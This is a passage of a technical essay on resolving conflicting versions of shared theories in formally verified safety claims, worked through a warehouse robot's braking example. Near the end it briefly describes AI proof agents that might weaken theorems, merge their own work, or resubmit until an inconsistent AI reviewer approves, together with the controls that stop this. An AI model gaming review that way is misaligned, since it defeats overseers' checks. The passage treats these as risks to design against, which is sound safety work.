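Two systems in the table use language models in different ways. Agent-OM uses a commercial model to find mappings. It came second on anatomy, but in the conference test its mappings caused 136 consistency violations, more than any other system's. LogMapLLM uses a model only to check LogMap's uncertain mappings. On anatomy, this raised precision from LogMap's 0.917 to 0.964, while recall fell from 0.848 to 0.842, and the result stayed coherent. LogMapLLM also had the highest accuracy in two of five biomedical tasks for systems without training examples, although the published results for those tasks do not cover coherence.

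A judge helps less the more often it errs. Lushnei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, compared several models in this role with simulated judges that had fixed error rates. In OAEI's interactive test on anatomy, LogMap's accuracy rose from 0.880 without a judge to 0.912 with a perfect one. With a judge that was wrong 20% of the time it was 0.881, and at 30% it fell to 0.873. ALIN did worse with a judge that erred 10% of the time than with no judge. Even at that error rate, only about 75% of the judge's approvals in LogMap's test were correct. Roughly three quarters of the mappings LogMap sent to the judge were wrong, so a small error rate on those produced many false approvals.

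The hardest mappings concern basic assumptions about what exists. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, on 12 questions about defence ontologies whose correct answers a reasoner had already certified. The original model got 6 right and the version with specialised training got 7. Both missed a mapping that depends on treating an object's whole life as a process, just as a ship's career might be treated as one long event. Twelve questions are too few to rank the two versions, and stronger models might do better. But the paper's approach, in which the model proposes mappings and a reasoner tests them, is sensible at any level of ability. The reasoner can rule out a mapping, but it cannot confirm that "deceleration" in two modules refers to the same brakes.

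### Keeping contradictory theories apart

Another approach allows theories to conflict but controls what passes between them. Kent calls a system of theories polycosmic if each theory is consistent but the combination is not. The term comes from Patrick Cassidy's proposal for an ontology that could include contradictory theories as descriptions of different possible worlds. The two versions of Braking form a polycosmic system if they share the symbol b.

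John McCarthy proposed a notation for this, in which ist(c, p) means that sentence p is true in context c. An engineer can write ist(dry tests, b = 4) and ist(wet tests, b = 2) without contradiction, because neither formula gives b a value outside its own context. Lifting rules specify when a sentence that is true in one context is also true in another. For example, a rule could apply a stopping distance from the wet tests to the warehouse whenever its floor is wet.

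Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to encode everyday knowledge in logic, applies this idea on a large scale. Its builders divide the knowledge base into microtheories, each meant to be internally consistent. One can include the claim that vampires do not exist, while another, about a novel, includes the claim that Dracula is a vampire. A specialised microtheory inherits everything from the more general ones it names. This allows the same diamond conflict, because a warehouse microtheory that inherited from both versions of Braking would contain both values of b.

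Distributed description logics, which Alexander Borgida and Luciano Serafini developed in the early 2000s, separate the theories further. Each ontology describes its own set of objects, and a relation links objects in one set to objects in the other. Authors connect classes with two kinds of bridge rule:

- An "into" rule from class B to class H means that everything linked from a B is an H.
- An "onto" rule from class A to class G means that every G is linked from at least one A.

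Together, these rules can transfer knowledge from one ontology to another. Suppose every A is a B in the first ontology, with an onto rule from A to G and an into rule from B to H. Every G is linked from some A, that A is also a B, and everything linked from a B is an H. Every G is therefore an H. The second ontology gains this conclusion without importing the first one's axioms, and the first ontology doesn't change.

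Keeping ontologies separate protects each one but can also hide a conflict. Suppose one ontology has two disjoint classes, robots that stop from 2 m/s within 0.8 m and robots that do not. Onto bridge rules from both classes to "warehouse robot" in a second ontology require every warehouse robot to be linked from a member of each class. In a single merged ontology, no warehouse robot could exist, because it would have to belong to both classes. With bridge rules there is no contradiction, because the same warehouse robot can be linked from two different objects. The contradiction returns only if an author adds a condition that each warehouse robot is linked from at most one object.

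Contexts, microtheories and bridge rules all preserve local consistency, but conclusions that need facts from both sides no longer follow automatically. "No contact" depends on how far the robot moves and how far away the scanner detects an obstacle, so it cannot be proved until a rule transfers one of these facts to the other side. If rules transfer both values of b into the warehouse, they transfer the contradiction too. Requiring rules for these conclusions is reasonable, since somebody has to write each rule and can be asked to justify it. An engineer who uses bridge rules for physical objects should also require each object to have at most one counterpart, so that two incompatible descriptions of a robot cannot pass as descriptions of two robots.

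### The mapping that repair would delete

Automatic repair can produce the same separation without anyone choosing it. Suppose an engineer treats the two versions of Braking as separate ontologies and maps each symbol in one to the symbol with the same name in the other. Equating the two decelerations gives 4 = 2, so this mapping is a conflict by itself, and a repair program has to delete it however high the mapping's confidence. The mapping between the two stopping distances fails in the same way.

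If both versions also link stopping distance to the robot's actual movement, the conflict spreads, because they give different distances for the same starting speed. The program must then delete either the mapping between the two speeds or the mapping between the two positions. If it deletes the second, the specification is coherent again, but it now describes two robots, one with better brakes than the other. All the deleted mappings were true, and the false brake figure remains because the program can delete only mappings.

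Confidence scores based on neighbours would not help here. They work for "arm" and "upper limb" because a wrong mapping usually has few mapped neighbours. Two versions of one theory have nearly the same symbols, so almost every mapping between them gets a high score, including a wrong one between two different decelerations.

Deletion is correct if the two teams tested the brakes on different floors, but only their test reports can show that. An engineer can still use a repair program to find the smallest sets of mappings that conflict, as long as it reports them to the modules' owners and deletes nothing. Reviewing 13,358 deletions by hand would be impractical for a medical terminology, but a safety claim usually depends on far fewer mappings, and the owners can start with those its proof uses.

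## Choosing a remedy for a safety claim

When two versions really conflict, an engineer can usually choose a remedy by answering five questions. The early ones rule out remedies that would leave the safety claim without a valid argument. The last asks how much work the remedy takes, because an easy remedy is useless if the resulting proof doesn't apply to the robot.

| Question | Answer | What to do |
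|---|---|---|
| 1. What kind of difference is it? | Wording | Agreement, after a renaming |
| | Definition | Go to question 2 |
| | Fact | Go to question 3 |
| | Value | Ask the people with authority over the specification |
| 2. Does the shared theory appear in an interface? | No | Isolation |
| | Yes | Translation, or agreement if re-proving is cheap |
| 3. Must claims from both modules meet in one theorem? | No | Isolation |
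| | Yes | Go to question 4 |
| 4. Has anyone shown that one version is wrong? | Yes | Agreement on the other version |
| | No | Proof under both versions |
| 5. What does re-proving cost? | Little | Carry out the chosen remedy |
| | Too much | Test the brakes first, or narrow the claim |

### The reasons behind the questions

How to settle a difference between the versions depends on what kind of difference it is. A program can match two spellings of one symbol, and a proof can relate two definitions. Only a brake test can settle a disagreement about b, and no test can settle how much risk is acceptable. To tell a definition from a fact, the engineer can ask whether any measurement could show that one version is wrong. If version 1 measured stopping distance from the moment the brakes engage and version 2 from the moment the scanner triggers, no measurement could refute either choice. But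 if the versions give different decelerations for the same robot on the same floor, a single test can refute at least one of them.

One release can mix several kinds of difference. Version 2 of Braking might rename b, measure stopping distance from a different moment, and lower the guaranteed figure. The engineer should treat each of these changes separately, because a reviewer who reads a long list of renamings may overlook the one changed number.

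If a definition is used only inside a module's proofs, it can differ from another module's version without harm, so a private copy is the remedy that takes the least work. If the definition appears in an interface, other modules depend on how the two versions relate, and a translation specifies this once for all of them. Question 2 applies only to definitions, because a private copy of a factual theory can still put a false premise into the certificate.

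Isolating two factual theories is enough only if nobody relies on both at once. Suppose a battery module uses version 1 to estimate how much energy each stop recovers, and its only output is a charging schedule. If version 1 is wrong, the robot charges at the wrong time, but "no contact" does not depend on the schedule, so isolation is enough. Isolation is not enough if the scanner needs a minimum charge to work, because the safety argument then depends on both versions. It is also not enough if a manager approves the robot based on both claims, even if no theorem joins them, because both claims must then be true of the same robot, just as if one theorem stated them together.

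If someone has shown that a version is wrong, every module should stop using it, since a valid proof from a false premise is no evidence of safety. Before rejecting a version, the engineer should ask for a specific error, such as a miscalibrated speed sensor in the first brake test, because an older date or a lower version number does not show that a figure is wrong. A version that nobody has refuted may still be correct, so the safety argument has to allow for it.

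Re-proving requires computer time, repairs, expert review and sometimes a new approval. Ammann notes that the effort of formal proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and expects AI tools to change this. The human work will probably shrink more slowly, because someone still has to confirm that the new figure applies to this robot. When re-proving would take a lot of work, an afternoon spent testing the brakes could refute one version and halve that work. The engineer can also narrow the claim, for example by limiting the robot to a lower speed. The effort of re-proving does not justify isolating two contradictory theories when the same safety claim depends on both.

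### Agreement and isolation compared

The best argument for having every module use the same version is that the robot has only one set of brakes. With a shared version, "stopping distance" has one meaning, theorems combine without a mapping, and a new brake test requires only one correction. Rechecking the proofs after that correction also exposes theorems that relied on the old figure. Reviewers have fewer assumptions to read, which matters more as AI takes over the proofs. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will concentrate in the specifications and their assumptions, which people still need to audit carefully.

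The best argument for isolation is that agreement can destroy useful work and evidence. Moving a module to another version means repeating its proofs, and an automated repair may weaken a theorem along the way. Agreement also removes one team's measurement from the specification, and that measurement may be the correct one. Isolation preserves both teams' work as they checked it. It also keeps the disagreement visible if each interface states its factual assumptions.

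When two claims are about the same brakes, isolation is better while the teams compare their tests, because it discards nothing. But it cannot produce the final theorem, since "b = 4" and "b = 2" cannot both be true. Agreement on one version can produce that theorem, but only evidence about the brakes can justify the choice of version. Without that evidence, the engineer needs a remedy that does not require choosing.

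### Proving the claim under every live version

The fourth remedy treats the correct version as an unknown and covers each possibility:

1. State the safety claim in terms that mean the same in every version, such as position and time.
2. Build both modules on version 1 and prove the claim.
3. Build both modules on version 2 and prove the same claim.
4. Conclude that the claim holds if either version is true.

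The last step is reasoning by cases. If V₁ implies S and V₂ implies S, then "V₁ or V₂" implies S. Each case uses only one version, so the proof avoids the contradiction that lets a merged theory prove everything.

When one version's assumptions are weaker, a proof under that version also holds under the other. If version 1 assumes b ≥ 4 and version 2 assumes b ≥ 2, a proof from b ≥ 2 works for both. Engineers can often make one version's assumptions weaker by replacing exact figures with bounds. A proof for every b ≥ 2 also covers cases that separate proofs for b = 4 and b = 2 would miss, such as a robot with b = 3.

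Which deceleration is the cautious assumption depends on the claim. Suppose the robot carries boxes that slide off at any deceleration above 3 m/s². In an emergency stop, the boxes stay on under version 2 but fall under version 1, so version 1 is the worse case for the boxes even though version 2 is the worse case for avoiding the obstacle. Assuming only the bound b ≥ 2 is not enough to prove that the boxes stay on, because it allows b = 4. No such proof can succeed under both versions, so the engineer needs to test the brakes or strap down the boxes.

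### Reasoning with a set of models

Philosophers and statisticians use a similar method when the evidence does not justify a single probability. If an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) explains how a set of probability functions can represent such a state of belief, and compares the set to a committee in which each member has definite probabilities. The highest probability any member gives an event is the upper envelope, which is 2/3 for blue. For a safety claim, the upper envelope of the chance of harm is the figure to compare with the permitted risk.

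Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply this idea to AI systems that must decide whether an action is safe. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, with one unknown member being right. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm cannot be lower than the right member's estimate.

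Some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues rank them by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose version 1 has probability 0.70, version 2 has 0.29, and a third version with b = 1 has 0.01. The fractions are 1, about 0.293 and 0.01. With α = 0.1 the rule keeps versions 1 and 2, but with α = 0.3 it drops version 2, which may be the true one. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, that theory has a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying in the set as data arrive. To have 95% confidence of keeping a true version that started at 0.29, α must be below 0.05 × 0.29 = 0.0145. The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start.

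Keeping more theories restricts what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The rule rarely rejected an action when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. The same trade-off applies to the warehouse robot. If the engineer also had to allow for b = 1, the robot could travel at only about 1.26 m/s with a 0.8 m zone.

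In each case of the proof, both modules must use the same version. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show why by naming each unknown. In their example, a fair coin and an unknown yes-or-no fact determine a colour. "Yes" always gives red, while "no" gives green after heads and blue after tails. If the fact is the same after heads and tails, the extreme possibilities are certain red and an even chance of green or blue. If heads and tails each have their own unknown fact, an even chance of red or blue also becomes possible. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that combining programs with named unknowns gives bounds at least as tight as those from an earlier standard method.

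For the robot, the named unknown is the version of Braking. Suppose two identical robots travel at 2 m/s, one behind the other, and brake at the same moment. Under either version, both stop in the same distance, so the gap between them doesn't change. If each robot's module could use a different version, the engineer would have to consider a front robot that stops in 0.5 m and a rear robot that needs 1.0 m. The engineer would then have to add half a metre to the gap to prevent a collision that can't happen under either version.

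The plans for guaranteed safe AI allow for this kind of reasoning. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to be relative to a single world model, a set of world models or a probability distribution over them. In their formal version, a world model can return a set of probability distributions for what happens after an action. At the ARIA discussion that Dalrymple reported in 2024, researchers considered adding named uncertain variables to a probabilistic modelling language, but had not settled how to implement the names.

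### The braking example under each remedy

The remedies permit different speeds for a robot whose scanner triggers the brakes 0.8 m from an obstacle.

| Remedy | Condition on speed v | Highest speed with a proof of "no contact" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on version 1 | v²/8 ≤ 0.8 | 2.53 m/s |
| Agreement on version 2 | v²/4 ≤ 0.8 | 1.79 m/s |
| Isolation | The two stopping distances are unrelated | No joint theorem |
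| Translation | 2 × v²/8 ≤ 0.8 | 1.79 m/s |
| Proof under both versions | v²/8 ≤ 0.8 and v²/4 ≤ 0.8 | 1.79 m/s |

Three remedies give the same speed for different reasons. Using version 2 in both modules gives a theorem that depends on b = 2. Translating between the versions makes the two theorems comparable, but it does not show which version describes the real brakes. Proving the claim under both versions gives a theorem that holds whichever of the two is true.

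If b is really 4, a robot moving at the cautious speed of 1.79 m/s would stop in 0.4 m, half the available distance, and take about 28 s to cross a 50 m aisle instead of 20 s. The lost time gives the warehouse's owner a reason to pay for another brake test.

Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car suggests a way to recover some of the speed. The car has a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings, and monitors that check during operation whether the main system's assumptions still hold. Similarly, the robot could travel at 2.53 m/s while a monitor confirmed a deceleration of at least 4 m/s² in its routine stops, and slow to 1.79 m/s otherwise. The monitor would have to detect weak brakes before an emergency, because a robot already braking for an obstacle from 2.53 m/s would be too close to stop in time. The floor could also become wet between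 routine stops, so this design needs its own safety argument.

### A bound on the chance of failure

Probabilities make the difference between the remedies clearer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

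P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not-A) P(not-A).

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

For the robot, let X be the event that a contact occurs during one emergency stop, and A the event that the versions the proof uses are true. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that version 1 is true with probability 0.70 and version 2 with probability 0.29, leaving a 0.01 chance that neither is true. Each module has a certificate that allows a 0.0001 chance of failure if its version is true, perhaps because a part may break. The first term of the equation is then at most 0.0002. Nobody knows how likely a contact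 is if the versions are false, so the cautious choice is to set that probability to 1. The bound is therefore 0.0002 plus the chance that a version the proof needs is false.

| Remedy | Chance that a required version is false | Bound on the chance of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on version 1 | 0.30 | 0.3002 |
| Agreement on version 2 | 0.71 | 0.7102 |
| Isolation | 0.30 + 0.71 | 1.0102 |
| Proof under both versions | 0.01 | 0.0102 |

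The isolation row assumes that each module hides Braking behind its interface, so that the theorems can be joined. The joined proof requires both versions to be true, because the speed theorem needs version 1 and the scanner theorem needs version 2. If the versions contradict each other, they cannot both be true, so their probabilities p and q add up to at most 1. A bound that adds the chances that they are false, 1 − p and 1 − q, is then at least 1. Such a bound guarantees nothing, since every probability is at most 1, and better figures cannot bring it below 1.

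Proof under both does so well because its assumptions fail only if both versions are false. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a claim with a second, independent argument, because it is less likely that both arguments are flawed than that a single one is. If the two versions failed independently, both would be false with probability 0.30 × 0.71 = 0.213. Here the probability is 0.01, because when one version is false, the other is usually true.

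The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The two versions cannot both be true.
- A version counts as true if it predicts the stopping distance accurately enough for the claim. Nobody should expect the deceleration to be exactly 4 m/s².
- Each certificate's 0.0001 still applies after the engineer has re-proved the module under another version.
- The proof checker and the description of the scanner are correct, or the 0.0001 already allows for errors in them.

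The certificates' failures do not have to be independent, because the bound simply adds their probabilities.

The bound can be very pessimistic. The 0.7102 for version 2 is calculated as if contact were certain whenever version 1 is true, although a robot limited to 1.79 m/s would then stop in half the distance calculated under version 2. Stating the assumption as b ≥ 2 avoids this problem. If 0.70 is the probability that b is at least 4, and 0.29 the probability that it is between 2 and 4, the weaker assumption is false with probability 0.01, and a single proof under it gives the same 0.0102 bound as proof under both versions.

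The figures also apply to one stop at a time. Over 1,000 stops, the certificates' allowance adds up to 0.2, but the 0.01 counts only once if a version that is false at one stop is false at all of them. The chance of at least one contact is then at most 0.21. Treating each stop as an independent 0.0102 risk would make a contact look almost certain.

### Can anyone justify the probabilities?

An engineer may object that nobody can know that version 1 has a 70% chance of being true, and experience with software safety cases supports this objection. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, note that experts find it hard to state even one or two such probabilities. The paper also derives nearly the same bound as the one above. If an expert believes, with doubt x, that a system's chance of failure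 is at most y, the overall chance is at most x + y − xy. Most of this total usually comes from the doubt. To claim a failure chance of 0.001, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true figure is below 0.0001.

The objection weakens the case for agreement more than the case for proof under both versions. Suppose the engineer's advisers put the probability of version 1 anywhere between 0.20 and 0.90, but all put the probability of "neither" at 0.01. The bound for agreement on version 1 then ranges from 0.1002 to 0.8002, while the bound for proof under both stays at 0.0102, so an engineer who chooses proof under both has to defend only the probability of "neither".

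That number is still hard to defend, because it covers every mistake nobody has thought of. Ord and colleagues use hospital dosing errors to argue that a chance of about one in a thousand is not unreasonable for a mistake in each simple calculation. A brake report contains many calculations, so a team needs a good reason to put "neither" far below 0.01.

Tests can reduce the doubt faster than further argument. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 0.0005 of its demands, the occasions on which it has to act. Without test results, the expert can claim only a failure probability of 0.010495 per demand. After 50 demands without a failure, this improves to 0.000573. The tests must represent real use, and the testers must notice every failure. Fifty emergency stops on a dry track would not represent use in a warehouse with wet floors.

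The bound is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for certifying a robot. With these figures, proof under both versions would still rank first even if the chance of "neither" were ten times higher. But 0.0102 should not appear in a certificate without evidence for the 0.01.

### Differences of value

Some shared theories contain decisions about what people should accept. Suppose both modules import a theory called Risk. Version 1 permits a contact in at most 2% of emergency stops, and version 2 permits at most 1%. The bound of 0.0102 is within the first limit but slightly above the second. No measurement could show that either limit is false. If a resolver picked the newer version, the software would in effect decide how much danger the warehouse's workers should face.

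That decision belongs to people with authority over the specification, such as the regulator and the employer, after they have heard from the workers. Dalrymple and colleagues say collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria. Ammann lists this as an open problem for ARIA's programme, which is looking for ways to help different groups deliberate over acceptable risk and combine their preferences fairly. To prepare for this deliberation, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ, so that people can judge concrete situations instead of abstract limits.

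Meeting the stricter limit is a sensible temporary rule because it satisfies both versions. But it may slow the robots and leave workers with more to carry by hand. It may also be impossible to satisfy both versions. One might require the robot to stop whenever a person is near, while the other requires it never to block an emergency exit. If a person stands near the exit, the robot cannot always do both, and somebody has to decide which rule takes priority.

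The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain is an example of openly revising a safety requirement. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software that shuts down the reactor originally had to fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and later tests of the software supported it.

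Differences of value can also look like differences of fact. Two teams might publish different guaranteed decelerations from the same brake measurements because one chose a figure that 95% of the test stops exceeded and the other chose a figure that 99.9% exceeded. The teams disagree about how cautious a guarantee should be, so another brake test would not settle the conflict. Before ordering a test, the engineer should ask each team how it turned its measurements into a guarantee.

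## Recording the choice and checking it again

A certificate that contains only a claim and a proof does not show which remedy the engineer chose or which brake test the proof relied on. The claim "no contact" is worded the same under both versions of Braking, so a regulator who receives the proof a year later cannot tell from the wording which version it assumes. According to Ammann, one of the open problems of ARIA's programme is giving people who did not produce a proof good reason to trust that it concerns the system in question. Attaching a record of the remedy and the brake test to the certificate can give them much of that reason.

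### What the record has to name

A proof checker does not test whether a theorem's hypotheses are true, and authors sometimes leave hypotheses out of their written proofs. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) formalised five classical results in statistics and traced 32 mathematical conditions to their sources. The sources stated 22 of the conditions and assumed 9 without stating them, and the remaining one exposed a gap in a standard proof. Coretto picked the five results to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Still, there is little reason to expect a brake report to be more explicit about its assumptions than a statistics textbook.

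The record should list every assumption about the world, with the test that supports it, and include Lean's list of the axioms the theorem depends on. If an author leaves a proof step unfinished by using the command "sorry", the file still compiles with a warning, but the gap appears in that list.

The record also has to name the checker's version so that an outsider can repeat the check with the same software. If the checker turns out to have a bug like those in Lean's kernel, the team can also use the record to find the certificates that depended on the faulty release.

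*Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes the repair of an older set of proofs, and its archive would make a good example to follow. The archive contains the original sources, the repaired version, the contracts that limited the changes, and scripts that replay the checks. It also lists the exact releases of Isabelle and of Poly/ML, the compiler on which Isabelle runs, and one command rebuilds the proofs. For some early repairs, nobody kept the identifier of the AI model that proposed them. This does not weaken the proofs, because Isabelle checked every candidate, but a team that later caught one model weakening theorems would want to know which repairs came from it.

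### Lock files and content hashes

Many package managers already record the exact versions a resolver chooses in a lock file, and later installations follow that file instead of resolving again. Lake writes a similar file that gives the exact commit of each package.

A version number doesn't reliably identify a text, because somebody can publish different text under the same number. Lock files for npm and Cargo therefore also contain a cryptographic hash of each package, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A store is content-addressed if it identifies items by such hashes instead of by name.

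Gibb and colleagues note that each dependency in Nix specifies a single version, so Nix has no version ranges to resolve. The hash in a package's installation path normally covers the build instructions and everything the build uses, so changing a package also changes the path of every package that depends on it, directly or indirectly. If an engineer identified modules the same way, replacing b = 4 with b = 2 would change the speed module's identifier even if its own text stayed the same.

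Unison, a programming language, hashes each definition separately, after replacing the names in it with the hashes of whatever they refer to. Renaming b to "decel" would therefore leave the hash unchanged, whereas with Nix even a new comment in the source usually produces a new path.

Unison's method needs an adjustment for theories. Braking declares b as a symbol and fixes its value in a separate axiom, so the definition of stopping distance, v²/(2b), has the same hash in both versions, and the method would treat the two stopping distances as one. A theorem's identifier therefore has to cover the axioms its proof uses as well as the definitions in its statement. Different hashes do not prove a conflict, since equivalent axioms such as "b = 4" and "2b = 8" can have different hashes. If a team began testing empty robots instead of full ones without editing the theory, no hash would change,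 so the record also has to identify the test report.

### A record for the warehouse robot

Suppose the engineer has chosen proof under both versions. The record might look like this, with invented hashes, report numbers and dates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the robot is moving at 1.78 m/s or less when the scanner triggers, 0.8 m from a stationary obstacle, it does not touch the obstacle |
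| System | Warehouse robot, model W2, control software 5.3 |
| Theories | Braking 1 (hash 3f9a…), Braking 2 (hash c07e…), Mathlib (commit 81d2…) |
| Versions used | Case 1: speed and scanner modules both on Braking 1. Case 2: both on Braking 2 |
| Assumptions about the world | Either b = 4 m/s² (brake report 12) or b = 2 m/s² (brake report 31) |
| Checker | Lean 4.34.0, with its list of axioms attached |
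| Translations | None |
| Remedy and reason | Proof under both versions, because the reports disagree and nobody has found an error in either |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, by the brake-test team and both module owners |

The limit is rounded down to 1.78 m/s because the exact limit under version 2 is just under 1.789 m/s, and a robot moving at 1.79 m/s would need 0.801 m to stop.

The other remedies need different entries. After agreement, the record should keep the rejected version, its test report and the error somebody found, in case that finding turns out to be wrong. A translation needs the hash of the mapping and the name of its reviewer. An isolated copy needs an expiry date unless the two versions describe different things.

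If AI agents write the proofs, they should not be able to edit the record. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes a proof-writing system that guards against this. An agent with administrator rights could merge its work directly into the main version, so the developers confine it and give it a tool that can only request a merge. The merge goes ahead if the mechanical checks and a reviewer have both accepted the latest commit and neither has ever rejected it. A signed ledger holds the verdicts, and each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so it is hard to change an old entry unnoticed.

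Lean Pool's records suggest that AI reviewers can be inconsistent, so without the rule about past rejections, an agent could keep asking until it got a favourable verdict. But the rule alone would not stop an agent from changing a comment and trying again with a new commit.

### What ARIA wants from its storage layer

Most teams would keep their theories and records in git, which stores successive versions of files and merges text line by line. Merging this way works poorly for structured models. Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) gives the example of Semagrams, a diagram editor whose output was JSON, a text format for data. A user would have needed to know the program's internals to resolve a merge conflict in those files.

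Ammann wants a storage layer with these features:

- Merges combine structured objects, such as definitions and axioms, instead of lines of text.
- A merge conflict identifies the constraint that the merge would violate.
- The store can refuse a change unless a proof accompanies it.
- Abandoned branches stay in the history along with successful ones.

For the two versions of Braking, git would report at most that a line differs. The system Ammann describes could report that b would have two values, ideally with an interpolant such as "b > 3". Its history would also preserve the rejected brake figure.

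Requiring proofs gives limited protection. The store would still accept the 0.5 m theorem, because its proof from b = 4 is valid. Ammann says any stored theorem would be guaranteed true, but makes that guarantee subject to the proof checker and its axioms.

### Merges as pushouts

In *A Categorical Theory of Patches*, Mimram and Di Giusto (2013) worked out mathematically what a merge should be and how a system can store a failed one. They treat a file as a sequence of lines. A patch can insert or delete lines but keeps the remaining lines in order.

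Suppose a file contains the lines `a` and `b`. One author inserts two copies of `c` between them, giving `a c c b`, and another adds `c` and `d` at the end, giving `a b c d`. The merged file should be `a c c b c d`, the smallest file that contains both changes. This merge is a pushout, the same construction that combines two theories over a common part.

Some pairs of patches have no pushout. If one author inserts line c between lines a and b, and another inserts line d in the same place, the merged file could be a c d b or a d c b, and there is no reason to prefer either. Mimram and Di Giusto therefore extend the idea of a file so that some lines can have no fixed order. In the merged file, line a comes first and line b comes last, with c and d unordered between them. Every pair of patches has a merge in this larger system, and a program can store and edit an unresolved conflict.

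A later patch can resolve the conflict by putting c before d. If somebody else puts d before c, merging the two resolutions produces a cycle in which each line comes before the other. The system can store this cycle as well.

Many of the ideas in Pijul, a version control system, come from this work. Pijul's *Conflicts* explains that users can keep applying patches to a repository that contains a conflict and resolve the conflict later. According to Pijul's *Theory*, the program identifies each line by the hash of the change that introduced it and its position in that change. Two identical lines from different changes therefore remain distinct, as two symbols with different tags do in Clear. Jujutsu can also record a conflict in a commit, according to its *First-class conflicts*. LocalCharts' *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models* proposes using pushouts to merge scientific models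 too, with explicit conflicts where necessary.

Text and theories fail to merge in different ways. Suppose two teams insert "b = 4" and "b = 2" at the same place in a file. The patch system records a conflict, but an author can resolve it by keeping both lines, which leaves a valid text file containing a contradictory theory. If the teams had inserted their lines in different places, the merge would have produced the same contradiction without reporting a conflict. A pushout of two theories always exists, even when it is inconsistent, so a storage layer for theories also needs a rule that treats an inconsistent result as a conflict. It should store both axioms with their test reports, but no certificate should use them together until somebody has resolved the conflict.

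### What exists so far

ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann's team is still building and testing the open-source toolkit. The programme lists 22 theory teams, 15 of them still active. Their work includes defining "version-controllable serialisable data structures" for world models and certificates, meaning structures that a program can save and track through successive versions.

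CatColab, the Topos Institute's online modelling tool, has some of the features this requires. It first let several people edit one document live because that was easiest to build. In November 2024, the institute's *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* argued that collaborators would need version control for models and sketched a design.

Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced a way to import one model into another and choose which parts they share. For example, a user can import a predator–prey model twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, with a single population of rabbits in both. The June release, announced in Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), adds time-stamped snapshots that users can step through or restore. The announcement does not mention branches or merges, so the release appears to fall well short of Ammann's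 list.

*Eigenius* (Will, Brown and Fuchs, 2026) describes a working prototype of a database that comes closer. It stores data in unchangeable layers, each identified by a hash that also fixes the history before it. The database marks a claim as verified only after checking that its Lean proof is valid, that the terms in the statement correspond to classes in the database, and that a stored copy of those classes has the expected hash.

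Eigenius also separates verified claims from declared, observed and derived ones. It can hold two contradictory observations without making every sentence provable, so it could record two brake tests that disagree. To test the system, Will and colleagues recomputed a published study in cancer biology. All 52 derived conclusions held, but they found four discrepancies, including a sample size of 54 that should have been 51.

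Each translation in Eigenius has to declare what happens to the old theory's axioms. There are three options, and the table shows how each applies when moving the speed module's theorem to Braking 2.

| Policy | What happens to b = 4 |
|---|---|
| Adopt | It becomes an axiom of the new theory and contradicts b = 2 |
| Discharge | Somebody has to prove it from Braking 2, which is impossible while Braking 2 is consistent |
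| Relativize | It becomes a condition: "if b = 4, the robot stops within 0.5 m" |

Relativizing is the safest default for facts because it keeps the condition visible. Will and colleagues leave open the problem of merging branches whose structure and data conflict, and a diamond conflict can be such a case.

### Joining safety cases

Safety engineers also join arguments from different teams. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which linked boxes show claims, the evidence for them, and the context and assumptions they depend on. In modular GSN, one team's argument can rely on a claim that another team supports in its own module.

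Before joining two modules, engineers have to check that the claim one module needs matches the claim the other offers, and that the modules' assumptions are consistent. For the robot, the first check would pass, since 0.5 m is within 0.8 m, but the second would fail, since b = 4 in one module and b = 2 in the other. The second check would reveal this conflict even if both modules had kept Braking private, provided that they listed their assumptions.

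GSN's weakness is that people usually make these comparisons by reading. If both modules contain only the claim that "the brakes meet the manufacturer's guarantee", a reviewer may not notice that they refer to different versions of the guarantee. A solver can compare the figures reliably, but it cannot find an assumption that nobody formalised, such as that the floor is dry. The two methods work best together, with each assumption in the safety case linked to the matching axiom and test report in the certificate's record.

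### When to reopen the decision

A certificate can stop applying to a robot without any change to its proof. These events should trigger a review.

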